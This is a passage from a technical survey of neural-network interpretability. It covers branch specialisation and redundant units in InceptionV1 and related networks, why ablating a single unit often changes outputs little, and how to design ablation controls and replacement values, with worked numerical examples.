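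*Branch Specialization* also discusses why the same division keeps appearing. The earliest known case is AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches so that they could train it on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white edge filters and the other learned coarse colour detectors. The split reappears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they divide the early layers of other networks in two, and when they train on photographs of places rather than ImageNet. In an InceptionV1 whose first two layers have no branches, the main pattern in those layers' weights also separates colour from black and white. The branches may therefore separate groups of units that would have had few connections between them anyway.

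If that is right, members of one family will tend to share a branch because they share inputs and clients. But the pattern is less clear elsewhere. In AlexNet's later layers, *Branch Specialization* found only dozens of small clusters that were hard to tell from noise. The 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b has a disproportionate number of the block's boundary, eye and fur detectors, but not all of them.

### Features that cross branches

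These counts treat each unit as one feature. In an appendix, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* instead trains a sparse autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together. Each learned feature has a positive or negative weight for every unit, and the appendix measures the share of each feature's positive weight that falls on the 5 by 5 branch. This share was about 80% for the most concentrated feature and almost zero for some others. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the unit counts, but many features were spread over several branches. In a preliminary test on mixed5b, near the end of the network, most features were spread this way.

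Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued the search in mixed4a to mixed4e. The autoencoders in this study keep only the 32 strongest features active at each position and have 16 times as many features as the layer has units. Bozoukov trained them on whole blocks, using about a billion activations for each, and found these specialities:

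| Block | Branch | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | 5 by 5 | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | 5 by 5 | Animals in particular poses or parts of the picture |
| mixed4c | 5 by 5 | A mixture of poses and general animal features |
| mixed4d | 5 by 5 | Animal parts and particular species |
| mixed4d | 1 by 1 | Colours |
| mixed4e | 5 by 5 | Particular species |

In mixed4b, the features for left-facing and right-facing animals both drew mainly on the 5 by 5 branch, so this mirrored pair shares a branch, much as the curve detectors do. Bozoukov also found very similar features in mixed4b and mixed4c. Because these blocks are successive, the later feature may depend on the earlier one, and removing the earlier one could also weaken the later one.

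The evidence for specialisation is weaker here than for the curve units. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full classification, and the animal-part features in mixed4d have only about 0.4 to 0.6 of their weight in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 64 of the block's 528 units, or 12%. Bozoukov describes such figures as shares of a feature's norm, meaning the length of its weight vector. If the figures are ratios of two lengths, a feature with equal weight on every unit would score √(64/528), or about 0.35, so 0.4 would be only slightly higher than an even spread gives.

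A feature that spans branches is not necessarily duplicated. The autoencoder may give weight to a unit in the 3 by 3 branch because the unit carries the same information, or only because it detects something that often occurs nearby, as with the fur and dog units above. To tell which, a researcher would have to remove the feature's contribution from one branch and check whether the other branch alone still drives the later units that use the feature.

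Documented cases of true duplicates in parallel branches are rare. None of these three studies of InceptionV1 reports a pair of units in different branches that respond to the same thing at the same orientation and scale. One possible place to look is the object boundary detectors in mixed3b. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows four of them, units 151, 345, 368 and 376. If the channels are numbered in branch order, 151 is in the 3 by 3 branch and the other three are in the 5 by 5 branch, so the family would cross branches. Showing that any two of them are duplicates would require comparing their tuning curves, which the article does not do.

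*Diverse Branch Block* (2021) found that combining a 1 by 1 convolution with a 3 by 3 convolution worked better than combining two 3 by 3 convolutions. This suggests that a second branch is more useful when it differs from the first. The two 3 by 3 branches are duplicates only in design, though, and can learn quite different features.

### Residual blocks as parallel branches

Most convolutional networks designed since InceptionV1 have few explicit branches, but many are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. If y₀ is the input and f₁ and f₂ are the computations in two successive blocks, the result is

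y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Two consecutive residual blocks, f₁ and f₂, each add their output to the running sum that starts with the original input, y₀. If f₁ changes y₀ only slightly, f₂ receives almost the same input as f₁, and the two blocks work in parallel, like branches. If f₂ depends heavily on what f₁ added, they work in sequence. Real blocks fall somewhere in between. *Branch Specialization* reports that in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, residual blocks typically specialise, possibly because the exact depth of a block matters less there.

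*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) expands the equation for n blocks. The signal can go through each block or around it, so there are 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting one block removes half of them. In a 54-block residual network trained on CIFAR-10, deleting a single block made no noticeable difference to the error unless the block also shrank the grid. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no shortcuts around its layers, reduced its accuracy to chance.

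The open paths explain why the signal still gets through, but they do not show that another block computes the same features. Each of the 54 blocks might make a small, unique contribution that matters for few images. One way to investigate this is to compare deleting a block with an equally large disturbance unrelated to what the block computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this in a hybrid vision model and found that compensation by the rest of the network depended on the content of the removed block, not just on the size of the change.

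The closest documented case of copies in parallel paths comes from ResNet18, a small residual network. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, examined channels of a block's input and the matching channels of its output just before they are added. In some channels, the input detects a small version of a feature and the block's output detects a larger one, so their sum responds to both sizes.

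Longon used feature visualisation to generate an image that strongly excites each version, then applied two criteria. Enlarging the image for the input channel had to increase the response of the block's output channel, and the sum's responses to the two images had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other. About 18% of channels passed in each of two intermediate blocks, 23 in one and 46 in the other. They included detectors for slanted cylinders and a spotted texture. Longon does not give the pass rate for mismatched pairs of channels, so it is hard to know how many passed by chance.

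These are copies at different scales, so they are not true duplicates. In the channels that passed, the nine photographs that most excited the input version did not overlap with the nine that most excited the output version, so the two versions seem more likely to handle different cases than to back each other up. Longon's ablations replaced the sum, removing both versions at once, so they cannot show whether either version compensates for losing the other.

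### Copies inside polysemantic units

A feature can also survive in units that would not normally be listed as its detectors. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. It feeds a number of units in the next block that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, and that block has no equally clean car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features than it has units. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can then distinguish which of the two a unit's activity represents.

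Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car raises the activations of three of these dog units by 2 each, and a later unit adds them up, receiving 6 from the car. If a researcher removes one dog unit, the later unit still receives 4, which may be enough for the right answer. The remaining two dog units would not look like car detectors. Dogs activate them much more strongly than cars do, so the photographs that activate them most show dogs, and their correlation with each other or with the original car unit may be low.

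Olah and colleagues found the car feature by following the clean detector's outgoing weights to the next block. The same approach can work for other features if an earlier layer has a clean detector. Otherwise, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on the whole block and check which units each feature involves. Training a separate autoencoder on each branch would miss copies that combine units from different branches.

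Li and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each unit's activation in one network from the units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The same method could be used within a network to predict each unit in one branch from the units in the other branches. If four units together predict a fifth accurately, the fifth is nearly redundant, even if none of the four correlates strongly with it.

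### Counting redundant units

Principal component analysis, or PCA, extends this idea to a whole layer. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in the layer. To count such units, they record the layer's activations in a table with one column per unit and one row per position in each test image. PCA finds the combination of columns that varies most across the rows, then the combination that varies most among what is left, and so on. If the variances of these components are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_C for a layer of C units, the researcher looks for the smallest k with

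(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_C) ≥ 0.95

The layer then has C − k redundant units. A block of 480 units that needed 200 components would have 280 redundant ones. Casper and colleagues found similar trends when they let up to 15% of the variance go unexplained. They also found that the number of redundant units usually grows faster than the network's width.

For two units with equal variance and a positive correlation r, the first component explains a share (1 + r)/2 of the variance. This share reaches the PCA test's 95% threshold at r = 0.9, and the test then counts one of the units as redundant. It would do so for the fur and dog units in the earlier example, whose first component explains about 96% of the variance, although neither unit can replace the other on pictures of cats. The variance that the test ignores, up to 5%, can matter a great deal if it falls on a few categories.

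PCA also misses most of the copies in the previous section. Suppose ten curve detectors each respond with 9 to their own orientation and 2 to each neighbouring one, and curves are rare and equally common at all ten orientations. PCA needs nine components to explain 95% of the variance, so it counts only one of the ten units as redundant. The units are rotated copies of each other, but they fire on different images, and no linear combination of the others reproduces any one of them well. A low count of redundant units therefore does not mean that a layer has few feature families.

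A high count also does not mean that the units are safe to remove. Casper and colleagues prove this with a constructed network in which a final layer contains two exact copies of each unit, with large outgoing weights that nearly cancel. If both copies have an activation of 2 and their weights are 50.5 and −49.5, together they contribute 101 − 99 = 2, the same as a single unit with a weight of 1. Removing the second copy raises the contribution to 101. Each unit is perfectly redundant by the linear test, yet removing either one would badly disrupt the output. Conversely, a unit with completely distinctive activity can be removed safely if all its outgoing weights are zero.

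## Why removing one copy can change the output so little

Removing one member of a family often hardly changes the output. The copies may respond to different images, or the final decision may stay the same even though the scores change. Later layers may give the removed copy little weight, or another unit may become more active because the removed copy had been suppressing it. Several of these can happen at once, and not all of them involve one copy compensating for another. The worked examples below use made-up activations, weights and scores to keep the arithmetic simple.

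### Copies that respond to different images

Take ten curve detectors whose preferred orientations are exactly 36 degrees apart. Each has a Gaussian tuning curve, so its response to a curve d degrees from its preferred orientation is

r(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the tuning curve. Let σ be 20 degrees, and suppose a client adds up the ten responses with equal weights. When the researcher removes one detector, the client loses that detector's share of the total.

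For a curve at the removed detector's preferred orientation, that detector would have responded with 1, its two neighbours respond with about 0.2 each, and the others respond with almost nothing. The total would have been 1.4, so the client loses 1/1.4, or about 71%, of its input. For a curve midway between the removed detector and a neighbour, those two detectors would have responded equally, and the client loses 48%. At the neighbour's preferred orientation it loses 14%, and at about two thirds of all orientations it loses less than 1%.

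Averaged over all orientations, the loss is 10%. This follows from symmetry, because the ten shares add up to 100% at any orientation and every detector has the same average share. Wider tuning curves spread the loss over more orientations without changing the average:

| σ | Loss at the removed detector's orientation | Loss midway to a neighbour | Loss at the neighbour's orientation | Average loss |
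|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | over 99% | 50% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 20° | 71% | 48% | 14% | 10% |
| 40° | 36% | 32% | 24% | 10% |

With a σ of 10 degrees, each detector handles the curves near its own orientation almost alone, so the detectors divide the cases among themselves. With a σ of 40 degrees, several detectors respond to every curve, and removing one leaves the client with nearly two thirds of its input even at the worst orientation. These two situations can't be told apart from the average loss alone. For the real curve detectors in mixed3b, σ is probably no more than 20 degrees, since a neighbour's response has almost disappeared 36 degrees away. Those detectors are also unevenly spaced, so removing one next to a gap should do more damage on that side.

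The damage from removing one copy also depends on the downstream neuron that uses it. A circle detector that adds up all ten inputs loses 10% of its total input on every complete circle. A neuron that responds to a single curved edge loses up to 71% on a few images and almost nothing on most. The average loss is the same for both, but only the second neuron is likely to fail completely on some images.

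Many of InceptionV1's first-layer edge detectors divide the cases more sharply. These are Gabor filters, which respond to light and dark bands at one orientation. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues report that such filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. If we ignore the bias, whenever one filter of a pair computes s, the other computes −s. After ReLU they output max(0, s) and max(0, −s), so at most one of them is active at any position. "Complex Gabor" units in the next layer add the two:

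max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

The sum is the same whichever side of the edge is dark. Removing one filter makes the sum zero wherever that filter was active and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. A real complex Gabor unit also takes input from other filters at similar orientations, which may reduce the loss.

Vision transformers seem to divide cases among features in a similar way. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors in the second layer of one such network. Each responds to curves at a specific angle, and together they cover all angles. The paper also found features that respond to position, some to particular rows, columns or patches, which together cover the whole image. Removing one of these position features should mainly affect what the network computes about the part of the image it responds to, although the measurements show only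 when features respond, not the effect of removing them.

Casper and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each input is a string of N + 1 bits, and the first bit is 1 exactly when the other N contain an odd number of ones. The correct label is the first bit. A network can read that bit with one hidden unit, or it can use 2ᴺ units that each detect one pattern of the remaining N bits. With N = 10, the second method takes 1,024 units. If all patterns are equally common, removing one of these units lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though no other unit responds to its pattern.

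### Losses that the final decision hides

A classifier's label depends only on which category has the highest score, so removing a unit can change the scores a lot without changing the label. Suppose "Siberian husky" leads the next category by 4 points, and two identical copies of a detector each add 3 points to the husky score. Removing one copy reduces the lead to 1 point, which leaves the label unchanged, while removing both puts husky 2 points behind and changes the label.

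The probabilities reveal the loss sooner. If only two categories are in contention, the probability of husky is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead))

The probability of the correct class is 98% for the intact network, 73% with one copy removed and 12% with both removed. Removing either copy lowers the score by 3 points and removing both lowers it by 6, so the damage to the score is additive. The predicted label stays correct when either copy is removed alone, but becomes wrong when both are removed. The labels therefore show an interaction effect that the scores do not, meaning that the joint damage differs from the sum of the separate damages.

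The remaining copy is a backup on this image, because without it the label would be wrong. But it adds 3 points both before and after the ablation, so its activity did not change to make up for the loss. Three points from an unrelated detector, perhaps one for fur texture, would have kept the label correct just as well. So an unchanged label is poor evidence that the removed unit had a copy.

On another image, where husky leads by only 2 points, removing a single copy would change the label. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on how many images use the detector and how many of those have a small lead. If a detector contributes to the correct class's score on 2% of images, and removing it changes the label on a quarter of those, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

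Thresholds inside the network can also hide the effect of removing a detector. Szegedy and colleagues specify that every convolution in InceptionV1 is followed by ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Suppose a later neuron's inputs add up to −2, including +1 from a curve detector. Removing the detector lowers the total to −3, but the neuron outputs zero in both cases. The removal therefore has no effect through this neuron, even though the detector was active and had a sizeable weight.

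A threshold can also magnify the effect of removing a copy. If a downstream neuron has a bias of −4 and receives 3 from each of two copies, it outputs 2. Removing one copy lowers the total to −1 and the output to zero, even though half of the positive input remains. The copies can't back each other up here because the neuron activates only when it receives input from both.

A client that responded to the strongest copy, rather than to their sum, would behave differently again:

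| Activations of copies A and B | Sum, before and after removing A | Maximum, before and after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6, then 3 | 3, then 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 4, then 1 | 3, then 1 |
| 3 and 0 | 3, then 0 | 3, then 0 |

If a client takes the maximum of two copies, removing one changes nothing when both respond equally, but eliminates the whole response when only the removed copy responds. If the client of the ten curve detectors took the maximum, with σ at 20 degrees, that maximum would fall by 80% at the removed detector's preferred orientation and stay the same midway between that orientation and a neighbour's. The average loss would be about 5%, half that of the client that adds.

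Convolutions compute weighted sums. InceptionV1's pooling steps do take maxima, but they compare neighbouring positions within one channel and never compare one channel with another. A ReLU network can still build a maximum across copies in two layers. For activations a and b that are zero or positive,

max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a)

The first layer passes a along and computes max(0, b − a), and the second layer adds the two. Because a is subtracted from b, only the part of b that exceeds a reaches the second layer. If a researcher removes a before this calculation, all of b reaches it.

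### Pathways that suppress each other

InceptionV1's dog-head circuit contains this kind of suppression, because its left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other before later units combine them. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The weights distinguish the two directions, although the network could have detected dog heads more simply by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. For example, the units for a head with a neck detect the head only on the correct side. When the pathways join, their weights extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of both kinds of head converge on the same point.

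Suppose a picture of a left-facing dog gives the left-facing pathway an input of 1.0. The right-facing pathway gets 0.6, because it responds to some of the same parts. The left-facing pathway suppresses the right-facing one with a weight of 0.5, and a client adds the results:

1.0 + max(0, 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.0) = 1.1

The right-facing pathway contributes only 0.1, so someone who simply subtracted the left-facing contribution would expect the client to fall to 0.1. But removing the left-facing pathway also removes the suppression:

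0 + max(0, 0.6 − 0) = 0.6

The client loses 0.5 rather than 1.0. The increase in the right-facing pathway's activity, from 0.1 to 0.6, is disinhibition.

In the real circuit, each pathway suppresses the other. If the weight is 0.5 in both directions, the left-facing pathway falls to 0.7 and the right-facing one to 0.1, so the client starts at 0.8. Removing the left-facing pathway again lets the right-facing one rise to 0.6, so the client loses only 0.2.

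A picture of two dogs facing opposite ways might give both pathways an input of 1.0. Each pathway then falls to 0.5, and the client receives 1.0. If the researcher removes one pathway, the other rises to 1.0 and the client still receives 1.0. With a suppression weight of 0.8, each pathway would fall to 0.2, and removing one would raise the client from 0.4 to 1.0. This is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

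The result also depends on where in the pathway the researcher intervenes. Units in the same layer of InceptionV1 cannot affect each other, so the suppression must run from earlier units in one pathway to later units in the other. In the example with one-way suppression, removing only the last left-facing unit before the client lowers the client to 0.1, because the earlier left-facing units still suppress the right-facing pathway. Removing the whole left-facing pathway leaves the client at 0.6, and the difference of 0.5 measures the disinhibition.

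The right-facing pathway is only a partial backup. It supports the later unit that responds to heads facing either direction, but it now responds six times as strongly as before to a dog that faces left. A later unit that depends on the direction would receive a misleading signal. A test of the category label could miss this error because the picture still contains a dog.

Olah and colleagues worked out the circuit from its weights and left testing it by editing those weights for later work, so the size of the disinhibition is unknown. If a client still responds after an ablation, the signal may also be reaching it by the more direct routes that bypass both pathways. The researcher should therefore check the right-facing units. If their activity has risen, disinhibition explains at least part of the remaining response; otherwise, the direct routes are a more likely explanation.

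Disinhibition can also make the damage worse. Suppose a curve detector in mixed3b receives +1 from nearby lines and −2 from a mixed3a detector for the opposite orientation. Its total input is −1, so it doesn't fire. If the researcher removes the mixed3a detector, the total rises to +1 and the curve detector fires even though there is no curve.

Some layers make channels suppress each other without any learned negative weights. Local response normalisation divides each activation by a number that grows with the activity of nearby channels at the same image position:

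a′(c) = a(c) / (k + α Σ a(j)²)^β

Here a(c) is the activation of channel c, and the sum runs over channel c and the channels numbered closest to it. In a GoogLeNet layer list published by MIT CSAIL, the sum covers five channels, with α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75.

With k = 1, suppose two neighbouring channels each have an activation of 100 and the other channels in their windows are at zero. The denominator is (1 + 2)^0.75 = 2.28, so each channel outputs 43.9. Setting one of them to zero before the normalisation lowers the denominator to 1.68 and raises the other channel's output to 59.5. A later unit that adds the two outputs then loses 32% of its input. Setting the channel to zero after the normalisation leaves the other channel's output at 43.9, so the later unit loses 50%.

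The released channel may have nothing in common with the removed one, because the formula depends on channel numbers, not on what the channels detect. In the MIT CSAIL list, both normalisation layers come before mixed3a, so they act on early filters and cannot directly release a mixed3b curve detector or a dog-head unit. Some software versions divide α by the number of channels in the window, which would reduce the neighbour's rise in this example from 36% to 12%. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that small differences in these layers, introduced when a programmer moved the network to another library, significantly changed its behaviour. It is therefore worth checking that two ablation studies of "InceptionV1" used the same version before comparing them.

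Disinhibition can look like recovery from an injury, though an ablation involves no retraining. The researcher changes some activations and runs the same images again with the remaining weights unchanged. Language models have "backup heads", components that take over part of another component's work when a researcher removes it, also without retraining.

### Copies with unequal outgoing weights

Two units can have identical activity and still differ in how much the output depends on them. Casper and colleagues show this by widening a network. They start with a layer with activities u and outgoing weights θ, so the output is θᵀu. They then duplicate every unit, so the activities become [u, u], and choose new weights that keep the output the same.

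In one version the new weights are [θ, 0], so the originals keep their weights and the duplicates get zero. Removing a duplicate then has no effect. Removing an original does the same damage as in the narrow network, because its duplicate has no influence on the output.

In the other version the weights are ½[θ + b, θ − b], where b is a large constant. The b terms cancel as long as both copies are present:

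½(θ + b)u + ½(θ − b)u = θu

Removing the second copy of unit k changes the output by ½(b − θₖ)uₖ, which can be arbitrarily large. This generalizes the earlier example of a redundant unit that is not prunable.

For a single pair of copies and a single output, changing b covers both versions as well as equal sharing. With θ = 1 and u = 2, the pair's contribution to the output is:

| b | Weights | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
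|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 and −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 50.5 and −49.5 | 2 | −99 | 101 | 0 |

A researcher could easily misread the row for b = 1. Removing the second copy does nothing, which might suggest that the feature is unimportant, but removing the first copy eliminates the feature's whole contribution. The two units have identical activity, so comparing their activity could not predict this difference. In the last row, removing either copy does far more damage than removing both.

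These constructed examples do not show how often trained networks contain such pairs. Extreme cancellation is probably uncommon, because many training methods use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. For the pair in the table, this sum is ½(θ² + b²), which is smallest when b = 0 and the copies have equal weights. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, also favours equal weights for identical copies. Szegedy and colleagues applied 40% dropout to the inputs of InceptionV1's final layer, but not to the curve detectors in mixed3b.

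Real units usually feed several downstream units, and the relative weights of two copies can differ for each. One copy might feed a circle detector while the other feeds a spiral detector. Removing the first would then damage the response to circles but not to spirals. The copies respond to the same images, but neither compensates for the loss of the other, because each downstream unit takes its input from only one of them.

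A unit can be prunable because its outgoing weights are zero. Casper and colleagues also mention units that are rarely active and units whose signal is discarded by later layers. They note that units that are prunable one at a time may not be prunable together, as with the two copies that each added 3 points to the husky score.

A redundant unit can always be removed safely if the researcher is allowed to adjust the other weights. Suppose the activity of unit j is a combination of other units' activities, uⱼ = Σ cᵢuᵢ, and its outgoing weight is wⱼ. The researcher deletes unit j and changes each remaining weight to

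wᵢ′ = wᵢ + cᵢwⱼ

The output stays exactly the same. In the table, this gives the surviving copy a weight of 1 in every row. When the match is only approximate, Casper and colleagues choose the new weights to reproduce the original layer's output as closely as possible.

An ordinary ablation doesn't refit the weights, so it tests whether the network still works without the unit as currently trained. Refitting tests whether the information is still available in the layer. Performance can drop after ablation and recover after refitting, which means the remaining units could have served as backups but the later layers did not use them that way.

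Even without copies, a single unit in a wide layer may have little influence on the output. Casper and colleagues show that in an untrained network with random weights, each of a layer's n units accounts on average for 1/n of the variance in each output. For mixed3b, which has 480 units, that would be about 0.2%. This is only a rough baseline, because training can make some units much more influential than others.

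### Copies that feed one another

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b work in parallel, so removing one does not change the others' activity. But copies at different scales are usually in different layers, so an earlier one may be an input to a later one. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes a single, very tiny circle detector in the layer just before mixed3a. A larger circle detector in mixed3a takes input from it and from early curve detectors. Removing the tiny detector should therefore weaken the larger one too.

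Suppose a picture gives the tiny detector an activation of 4. The larger detector receives half of that, plus 3 from curve detectors, so its activation is 5. A later client adds the larger detector's activation to the tiny detector's signal, which another unit passes on unchanged, and receives 9. The results of removing each detector are:

| Removed | Client's input | Loss | Loss if the detectors worked in parallel |
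|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny detector | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Larger detector | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the two detectors worked in parallel, their separate losses would add up to the joint loss of 9. In series they add up to 11, because the 2 points that the tiny detector sends through the larger one are lost in both single ablations. Removing only the larger detector would not reveal that it depends on the tiny one, because the tiny one comes earlier and is unaffected. To check for this, the researcher can remove the earlier copy and record the later copy's activity.

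Curve detectors form a similar chain, from tiny ones in the layer before mixed3a, to simple ones in mixed3a, to those in mixed3b. Removing a curve detector in mixed3a should therefore affect any opposing detectors it had been suppressing, as well as every unit that takes input from the corresponding mixed3b detector.

Chains matter more in InceptionV1 than in a residual network because each block's output replaces its input. Information from mixed3a reaches mixed4a only if some unit in mixed3b passes it on. In a residual network, the running sum carries an earlier copy past the next block, so later layers can use both copies. The small and large versions of a feature that Longon found in ResNet18 are added together in such a sum. The block computes the large version from the same input that contains the small one, although the two look parallel in the sum. Removing the small version before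 the block could therefore weaken both, but removing the large version from the block's output cannot affect the small one.

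## Choosing what to remove and which images to measure

If removing one curve detector barely changes a network's accuracy, any of the mechanisms above could be the reason. They differ in what happens when other detectors in the family are also removed, and in which images the network then gets wrong. Distinguishing them requires several removals, controls that disturb the network about as much as the removals do, and images sorted by what the removed unit detects.

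### Which units to remove together

For the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, a basic schedule has 57 runs over the same images: one with the network intact, ten with a single detector removed, 45 with a pair removed and one with the whole family removed. Published ablations do not always remove whole channels. When Casper and colleagues measured how many units a convolutional layer can lose, they counted each position in each channel as a separate unit, so their random ablations removed scattered positions within channels rather than whole detectors.

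The tuning curves suggest how removing pairs of detectors will affect the network. If one of two neighbouring detectors is removed, the other might compensate on curves whose orientation is midway between theirs. Detectors for opposite orientations don't respond to any of the same curves, so the effect of removing both should be about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

Removing detectors only in pairs can miss a backup. Suppose three copies detect the same thing and any one of them is enough for the right answer. The classifier then still gives the right answer when any one or two copies are removed, and the damage appears only when all three are gone. The schedule therefore also includes removing the whole family at once.

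A unit outside the family could also be covering for it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a cheap way to search for such units, which they developed for language models. They remove a candidate u from the intact network and measure how much the output changes. Then they do the same in a network that has already lost a chosen set S, and score the candidate by the growth:

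growth(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

With the ten curve detectors as S, mixed3b has 470 candidates. The search takes two runs for each candidate and two reference runs, 942 in all. Measuring candidates only in the intact network could miss backups. Gong and colleagues prove that, while S is in place, a backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a unit that does nothing.

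They tested the search on GPT-2 small, an early language model in which eight attention heads are known backups for three others. Ranking heads by growth placed a random known backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when ranking by the damage from removing each head alone. They also removed the three main heads while holding the heads with the highest growth at their original outputs. The model did much worse than when those heads could respond, so their response had been compensating for part of the loss. The same test would work on the two dog-head pathways in InceptionV1, where it would separate the effect of disinhibition from what the right-facing pathway already contributed.

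### Controls

A two-point drop after removing ten curve detectors means little unless the researcher knows what removing any ten units would do. The usual control is a set of random groups of ten from the same layer. The curve detectors are all in the 5 by 5 branch, so it makes sense to draw the groups from the 66 units there that are unrelated to curves. If a family spans several layers, as circle detectors do, each random group should have as many units from each layer as the family does. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses random groups of this kind.

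Removing one random group of channels could do unusually little or unusually much harm, so the researcher needs many random groups for comparison. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels by how strongly each one concentrated on the tail of a Birman cat, and compared removing them in that order with removing them in 50 random orders. With 70% of the channels removed, the class probability was 0.61 for the ranked order and 0.83 for the random orders.

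Random units can still be too easy a comparison. If most of them are rarely active, removing ten hardly disturbs the network, and the curve detectors look important only because they are active more often. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* addresses this by matching the size of the disturbance. Replacing a block's output x by its mean x̄ adds Δ = x̄ − x to the network's running sum. The control adds the same numbers with the channels shuffled, so the disturbance has the same size at every position but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. In the smallest of the three models, removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and the shuffled version lowered it by 1.29, so most of that block's apparent importance came from its place in the network.

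The number of shuffles mattered too. In the largest model, three blocks seemed to do 0.12 to 0.14 points more damage than a single shuffle. The differences shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 when the blocks were compared with the average of ten shuffles.

Removing pairs of blocks requires more care than removing single blocks, because two disturbances can push the network in the same direction and add up. For the four pairs that interacted most strongly, the loss from removing both blocks exceeded the sum of the separate losses by 0.49 to 2.16 points. When the researchers shuffled each block independently, the excess was close to zero, which made the excess from removal look like evidence of compensation. When they used the same shuffle for both blocks, keeping the disturbances aligned, the excess was 0.40 to 1.32 points, and only one of the four pairs still stood out clearly.

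Shuffling suits a residual network, where blocks add to a running sum. In InceptionV1, activations after ReLU cannot be negative, but a shuffled change would push some channels below zero. A simpler control there is choosing random units with average activations and outgoing weights similar to the family's.

A control can also match the damage caused by the real ablation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the real set in depth, damage to the task and the size of the change in output. Removing these sets did not expose the known backups. The ranking score fell from 94% to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The backups therefore responded to the loss of the heads in the real set, not just to any loss of that size.

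Another control checks whether single units are the right thing to remove. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compares removing a unit with removing a random direction, which is a random weighted combination of all the units in a layer. Removing a unit concentrated the damage on fewer categories, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

### What to put in place of the activation

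Besides replacing a unit's activation with zero or its mean, researchers often replace it with the unit's activation on another image picked at random, which is called resampling. Each choice has its own side effects.

Take a simplified curve detector that outputs 9 at 11% of positions and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 0.99.

| Replacement | Where there is a curve | Where there is none | Typical size of the change |
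|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 becomes 0 | No change | 3.0 |
| Mean | 9 becomes 0.99 | 0 becomes 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Resampled | 9 becomes 0 in 89% of draws | 0 becomes 9 in 11% of draws | 4.0 |

The last column gives the root mean square change over all positions. Zero is a normal value for this unit, and setting the unit to zero doesn't affect positions without a curve. Using the mean makes the smallest change overall, but it adds a weak curve activation to every blank area, such as a wall, which never happened in training. Resampling uses only real activations, but it sometimes puts a strong curve activation where there is no curve. Its change is √2 times as large as the mean's, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

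Zero can be the worst replacement value for a unit that is always active. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studied registers, which are extra tokens that some vision transformers process alongside the image patches. Setting one network's registers to zero lowered its accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their means, with matched random noise or with the registers from other images left it at 62.0% or 62.1%. Accuracy therefore depended on having register-like values in those positions, but hardly on their exact content. The same test could detect content that did matter, since replacing the token that summarises the whole image with its mean lowered accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance.

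In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean activation. Going by the table, this is probably because units after a ReLU often output zero, so the later layers normally receive many zeros but not a constant low activation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the unit's activation told the later layers about this image. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, when it makes the image resemble a different one or contradicts what other units report. Only deletion measures how much the network relies on the unit. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage:

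a* = the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact network's output on image X, M(X, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Gradient descent adjusts a, starting from the mean. No replacement chosen without looking at the image can do less damage on average than the best constant. Choosing a replacement this way amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its damage is an average over constants, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

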